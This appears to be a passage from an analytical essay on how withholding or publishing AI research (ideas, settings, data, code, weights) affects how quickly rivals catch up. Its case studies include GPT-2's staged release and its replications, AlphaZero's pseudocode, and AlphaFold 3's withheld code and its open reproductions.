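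It is unclear how this affects the lag in months. Every rival can see from OpenAI's loss figures that pretraining still has large gains to offer, so they don't have to wait for the idea, but the figures don't give them the recipe. Followers can use agents too, and in Mozilla's fit up to September, task length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. But if finding the new methods requires the leaders' unreleased models, followers will wait longer.

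The effect on the gap in ability is easier to predict. A secret kept for six months gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. If recipes improved by an order of magnitude a year instead of half of one, the secret would be equivalent to 3.2 times the compute instead of 1.8 times, by Aschenbrenner's formula. Similarly, if the frontier moved twice as fast, a follower four months behind would lack as much progress as one eight months behind at the original pace.

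## What the cases imply for publication norms

A developer with a new result can publish or withhold the core idea, the settings, the data, the code and the weights separately. It can also keep the existence of the result secret. Each choice slows some people much more than others.

In December 2018 a member of a chess forum suggested that DeepMind release AlphaZero's source code and networks. Matthew Lai, an engineer on the project, replied in *Alphazero news* that this would add little scientific value and take a lot of work, because the program was closely tied to Google's internal systems. He wrote that "it's our ideas and algorithms that are important, not our implementation". DeepMind had therefore published detailed pseudocode, a readable outline of a program that a computer can't run, so that others could replicate the work easily.

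The chess volunteers' experience supports Lai's point about the ideas, since they built a very strong engine before they knew DeepMind's settings. But they lost months without those settings, and Lai could count the settings among the "algorithms" only because DeepMind had just published them.

People can also overlook a setting after it has been published. Lai's forum list includes the window of one million games from which training draws its positions, but Facebook's researchers still listed the window size as missing in their 2019 description of ELF OpenGo. Working code would have used the right value without anyone having to look for it.

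### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, and published a paper and the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters. It held back the larger ones because it feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues give OpenAI's account of this "staged release". The company released the version with 355 million parameters in May, the one with 774 million in August and the one with 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, it watched online forums for signs of misuse and gave four research institutions access to the model to study subjects such as disinformation and the detection of machine-written text.

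Withholding weights works only until someone else trains a similar model and posts it. The first person to try was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), he estimated he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google lent him the chips for free. OpenAI had published code for the model but not for training it, so he had to guess the learning-rate schedule, whether OpenAI had used dropout, and how it had joined the training texts together. He also had to use another optimizer, because OpenAI's needed more memory than his chips had. In June he announced that he would release the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

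His copy turned out to be much weaker than he had thought. OpenAI helped him measure its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better:

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

In his *Addendum*, Leahy blamed his training setup and hyperparameters, since he had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI. OpenAI had left out some of these details, and others may have been a beginner's errors. Rowan Zellers, who had led a similar project, thought that Leahy had trained on too little data.

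Leahy then decided not to release it. Toby Shevlane tells the story in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews. OpenAI's head of policy explained to Leahy how propagandists might use such a model, which moved him but did not change his mind. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of advanced AI, argued instead that GPT-2 itself would do little harm. But he thought its staged release was an early attempt to establish that researchers may take their time before publishing, a norm that would matter once systems were dangerous. Leahy agreed immediately because he did not want to become the well-known example of someone who broke the norm.

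Two master's students at Brown University did release a copy of GPT-2 in August 2019, although neither had worked on language models before. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe the 1.5-billion-parameter model in *OpenGPT-2*. They took their code and most of their hyperparameters from Grover, a model that Zellers's team had built to write and detect fake news. That team had published its training code in May, so withholding OpenAI's own code had protected GPT-2 for only about three months.

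The students had to guess how OpenAI had cleaned its data. They discarded every document shorter than 128 tokens, but a sample OpenAI released later contained documents as short as 40. Even so, their model reached similar perplexities on most tests. By Shevlane's comparison, it was generally slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 and better than the second largest.

They put the cost of training at about $50,000. According to Shevlane, they used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, because they trained ten models, and the first was the best. Gokaslan thought that a patient person could have done it for under $10,000. He said Google provided the computing because it wanted researchers to publish work that used its chips, and that for a while those chips were by far the easiest way to train such a model. Nvidia published its own training code that August but did not release the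 weights. Companies that sell chips thus have a commercial reason to share training code, even when a model's developers withhold it.

### What each side concluded

Gokaslan and colleagues concluded that withholding GPT-2 was pointless because so many people could replicate it. They also argued that large language models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text, so a public copy would help defenders.

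Solaiman and colleagues wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could rebuild GPT-2 from what OpenAI had already published. But they thought delaying its full release had been useful for studying the risks. They had found little evidence of misuse, and the people who discussed misuse online seemed to lack the skill to carry it out. They expected staged release to hinder attackers with few or moderate resources much more than it would hinder states.

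Poor communication made the episode harder for both OpenAI and the teams replicating GPT-2. OpenAI's staff complained that they mostly couldn't find out how far other teams' replications had progressed. The Brown students had emailed GPT-2's researchers for technical advice and received no answer.

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success that kept a comparable model out of attackers' hands for about four to seven months. Several companies cooperated. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs waited for OpenAI before releasing larger models, although AI21 thought OpenAI was exaggerating the risk. But one group was enough to end the delay, and in September Salesforce also released a model slightly larger than GPT-2. Because hardly any misuse appeared, the episode is better evidence of how long such a delay can last than of how much harm it prevents.

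A staged release also fails if the weights leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability AI first offered it only as an online service in 2022, and its weights leaked 12 days later.

### When publication helps attackers

Both sides in the GPT-2 dispute borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers commonly publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether those arguments carry over to AI.

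Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and could not have got it otherwise. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. A new insight helps strong research groups that had not quite reached it themselves. Code helps weaker groups, since strong ones can write their own from the paper. Weights help people who can't afford to train the model.

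How much publication helps defenders depends on whether a defence exists and how quickly it can spread. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user. Misuse of AI often exploits social habits that nobody can update this way. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice by phone. People could protect themselves by no longer trusting familiar voices, but that would have serious drawbacks. Detection may not help enough either, because an attacker can run the detector privately and send only the texts it misses. Grover's developers found that the texts left after such filtering were harder to detect.

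Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They consider only security and add that publication's other benefits could still outweigh the harm.

They also reject the reasoning that Gokaslan and Cohen used. If every researcher publishes because somebody else soon will, everybody publishes. They think researchers should instead ask which rule they would want the whole field to follow. Whether this is good advice depends on how many groups could break the rule. In 2019 a couple of students with borrowed chips could copy GPT-2. Copying GPT-3 a year later took millions of dollars, so a rule among the few companies that could afford it had a much better chance of holding, at least for a while.

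Hacking is a good test of the framework because defenders can fix the flaws that attackers exploit. Open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by several months, so if developers give defenders early access to closed models, the defenders have time to find and repair many flaws before attackers can download a comparable model. The same delay would help much less against voice fraud.

### AlphaFold 3 and its pseudocode

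DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 led to a dispute about code. The program predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, had come with open code, which biologists adapted for many other uses. The AlphaFold 3 paper, published in *Nature* in May 2024, included pseudocode but no code or weights. Scientists could use the program only through a website.

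Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues protested the missing code within days in a letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and had repeatedly asked for the code without receiving it. The AlphaFold 3 website allowed ten predictions a day and did not accept new drug-like molecules, although predicting how these bind was one of the paper's main claims. Wankowicz and colleagues estimated that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. More than 1,000 scientists signed the letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*.

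Magdalena Skipper, the editor-in-chief of *Nature*, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said that the journal sometimes accepts restrictions on code, for reasons that include biosecurity, and then asks for alternatives such as pseudocode. DeepMind wanted to balance research access with protecting its business, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, which quotes a *Nature* news story. DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs uses AlphaFold3 to develop drugs.

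DeepMind soon promised to release the code within six months. According to Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind released the code and weights for academic use on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial purposes, but only academics could get the weights, and they had to request them.

By then, others had started rebuilding the program from the paper. The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, four months after the paper and two months before DeepMind's code. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed with Boltz-1 in November. ByteDance also released Protenix, which *Explainable AI reveals the allosteric blind spot in protein-ligand binding predictions* describes as an open-source version that keeps AlphaFold 3's design. The letter was therefore right that turning the pseudocode into a program would take months.

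The first copies of AlphaFold 3 came close to it on many tests. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* reports that AlphaFold 3 was slightly ahead on average, but that the differences were within the margin of error for pairs of proteins and for proteins with small molecules. The paper attributes AlphaFold 3's lead to extra training data for complexes with RNA and DNA. On a check for physically impossible structures, 58% of AlphaFold 3's top predictions passed, against 43% of Boltz-1's and about 27% of Chai-1's. A modified version, Boltz-1x, passed 97% of the time.

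Outside testers found a larger gap on antibodies, which many drugs are based on. In *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches*, each program had 100 attempts at every structure, and AlphaFold 3 generally beat Boltz-1 and Chai-1 at predicting how antibodies and immune-cell receptors bind their targets. On another benchmark, cited in *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*, AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 47.9% of antibody tasks, well ahead of the other models. Among newer copies, Boltz-2 ranks slightly below AlphaFold 3 in *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction*, and *Accelerating Biomolecular Modeling with AtomWorks and RF3* reports that RosettaFold-3 narrows the gap.

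The most open reproduction of AlphaFold 3 took the longest. The OpenFold Consortium, a non-profit group, released a preview of OpenFold3 on 28 October 2025. The consortium said the preview matched AlphaFold 3 on single RNA molecules, which no other open model had done, but still listed full parity as a future goal. On 13 March 2026 the consortium released the training data and code, and reported competitive results on most types of molecule.

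Withholding the code and weights kept ordinary biologists from running AlphaFold 3 freely for six months, while a well-funded start-up needed only four to build something similar. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's account of who needs code and weights. Withholding them also encouraged competitors. Boltz-1's licence allows commercial use, and Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that five drug companies worked together to train OpenFold3 on their private data. DeepMind has kept its clearest lead on antibodies, but it is uncertain whether this comes from anything it left out of the paper.

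### The case for delay

Delaying a paper is the mildest form of secrecy, because it ends when the paper is published. Cottier estimated for Rethink Priorities that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper four months later than it could have, and that DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by nine months. Both companies seem to have waited partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thinks the delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, but he did not calculate by how much.

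The GPT-3 delay is a more convincing example than the Gopher delay. OpenAI's richest rivals did not know how well scale worked, so the four-month delay probably held them back for most of the time they would have needed to find out themselves. By the time DeepMind finished Gopher, OpenAI had already published the main lesson, so DeepMind's nine-month delay could hide only the details and the confirmation that the approach worked elsewhere.

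The chess volunteers lost months while the full AlphaZero paper was in peer review, even though nothing dangerous was at stake. Delaying publication for safety makes sense when there is a particular risk, but would be a bad general rule.

Cottier also made three proposals, which he held with little confidence:

- Leading developers should talk privately about the risks of disclosing important algorithmic insights. He guessed that well-prepared talks would have a 20% chance (90% interval 1% to 50%) of leading them to publish one fewer insight a year as important as Chinchilla's ratio of text to model size.
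- Developers should not publish large new datasets. They could instead let outsiders train models on the data without receiving a copy.
- Leading developers should spend more on keeping their research secure.

He ranked what developers might publish by potential harm, from most to least: algorithmic insights, training data, models, software tools and training code. The CLIP case supports putting insights above data, because OpenAI's short description of its private data was enough for Meta's researchers to build a better dataset. A developer that wants to protect its data would have to withhold the description as well.

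The human-feedback case fits Cottier's ranking less well, because outsiders took years to reproduce OpenAI's results, partly because they lacked its training code. Cottier studied large language models, whose builders mostly had their own code or could use Nvidia's. Code matters more when a method depends on many small choices that nobody thinks to write down.

### The case for openness

Scientists protested over AlphaFold 3 mainly because a website with a daily limit did not let them test its claims on a large scale. AlphaZero was similarly hard to verify, since nobody outside DeepMind could play against it. CLIP was much easier to judge because OpenAI had released its weights.

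Verification therefore requires access to the system more than knowledge of how to build it. The access does not have to be public if a trusted reviewer can run the tests. *Nature* accepted the AlphaFold 3 paper without giving Dunbrack the code. When *Nature* published the R1 paper 16 months later, DeepSeek disclosed most of the settings it had left out in January, which suggests that journals can get companies to disclose more.

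Safety research also needs access. Zellers told Shevlane that the biggest danger was withholding models, because defenders would be unprepared when attackers built their own. He gave Grover's largest version to researchers who emailed him, after doing little more than searching their names online. OpenAI used contracts that required partners to submit papers 30 days before publication. The company could block a paper only on safety grounds. This was safer, but Solaiman and colleagues admit that negotiating each agreement individually would not work at a larger scale. Neither approach lets outsiders study how training shapes a model, which requires a fully open one such as Pythia.

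A third argument for openness is that secrecy concentrates power. Wankowicz and colleagues warned that the cost of training was leaving much computational research to profit-making companies. Publishing a recipe does little about that, because the reader still has to pay for the training. Releasing the weights helps much more. Cottier estimated that anyone who downloaded BLOOM, which is about the size of GPT-3, could generate 150 million words for about $240, a tiny fraction of what Meta had spent on its copy of GPT-3. The low price helps propagandists as well as universities, so this argument is strongest for models that would do little harm if misused.

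### What companies disclose now

In 2022 Cottier gave a 70% chance that OpenAI, Google and DeepMind would become more closed about language models, and they have. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay strategically important papers on generative AI by six months, and that its researchers found it harder to get approval to publish. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they disclose, was 40 out of 100 in December 2025, down from 58 the year before. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the index had changed some questions and added companies. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

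Two decisions in November 2026 show that companies disagree even about publishing evidence of their progress. Anthropic gave the evaluator METR internal data to assess how fast the company's research was accelerating. It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. The same month, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and wrote that AI might soon bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining.

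Rivals with enough money and skill could gain more from OpenAI's figures than from its settings, as they did from the news of GPT-3's results. The gain is probably smaller now, because every leading developer already invests heavily in scale. The figures also benefit the public, since METR used them to calculate how much progress had accelerated. Anthropic's approach gives rivals less, but the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence that isn't public.

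### Which disclosures matter most

The effect of withholding depends on who is trying to catch up:

| What the developer withholds | What happened in the cases | Whom it slows most |
|---|---|---|
| That the approach works | GPT-3's four-month delay probably held back Google and DeepMind | Rich rivals |
| Settings | Leela's volunteers lost months | Teams that can't afford many trials |
| Data | Meta matched CLIP from a short description of its data | Teams without a good selection method |
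| Code | Grover's code replaced GPT-2's within about three months, but human feedback took years | Small or inexperienced teams |
| Weights | Comparable models became available after four to seven months for GPT-2 and four for AlphaFold 3 | Everyone who can't pay for training |

For a developer worried about misuse, the weights matter most, because they let people skip training and cannot be recalled once public. A developer worried about a race between companies should think hardest about announcing that a new approach works. Settings, data and code come in between. Withholding them delayed well-funded rivals by weeks or months in most cases, though it hurt small teams and academics more. KataGo and Chinchilla show that rivals may soon find something better than the recipe a company keeps secret.

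The safest details to publish are the test conditions (the prompts, the time limits, the number of attempts and the opponent's hardware), which help a rival very little with training. When developers left these conditions unclear, outsiders could not tell whether OPT really trailed GPT-3 on a reading test.
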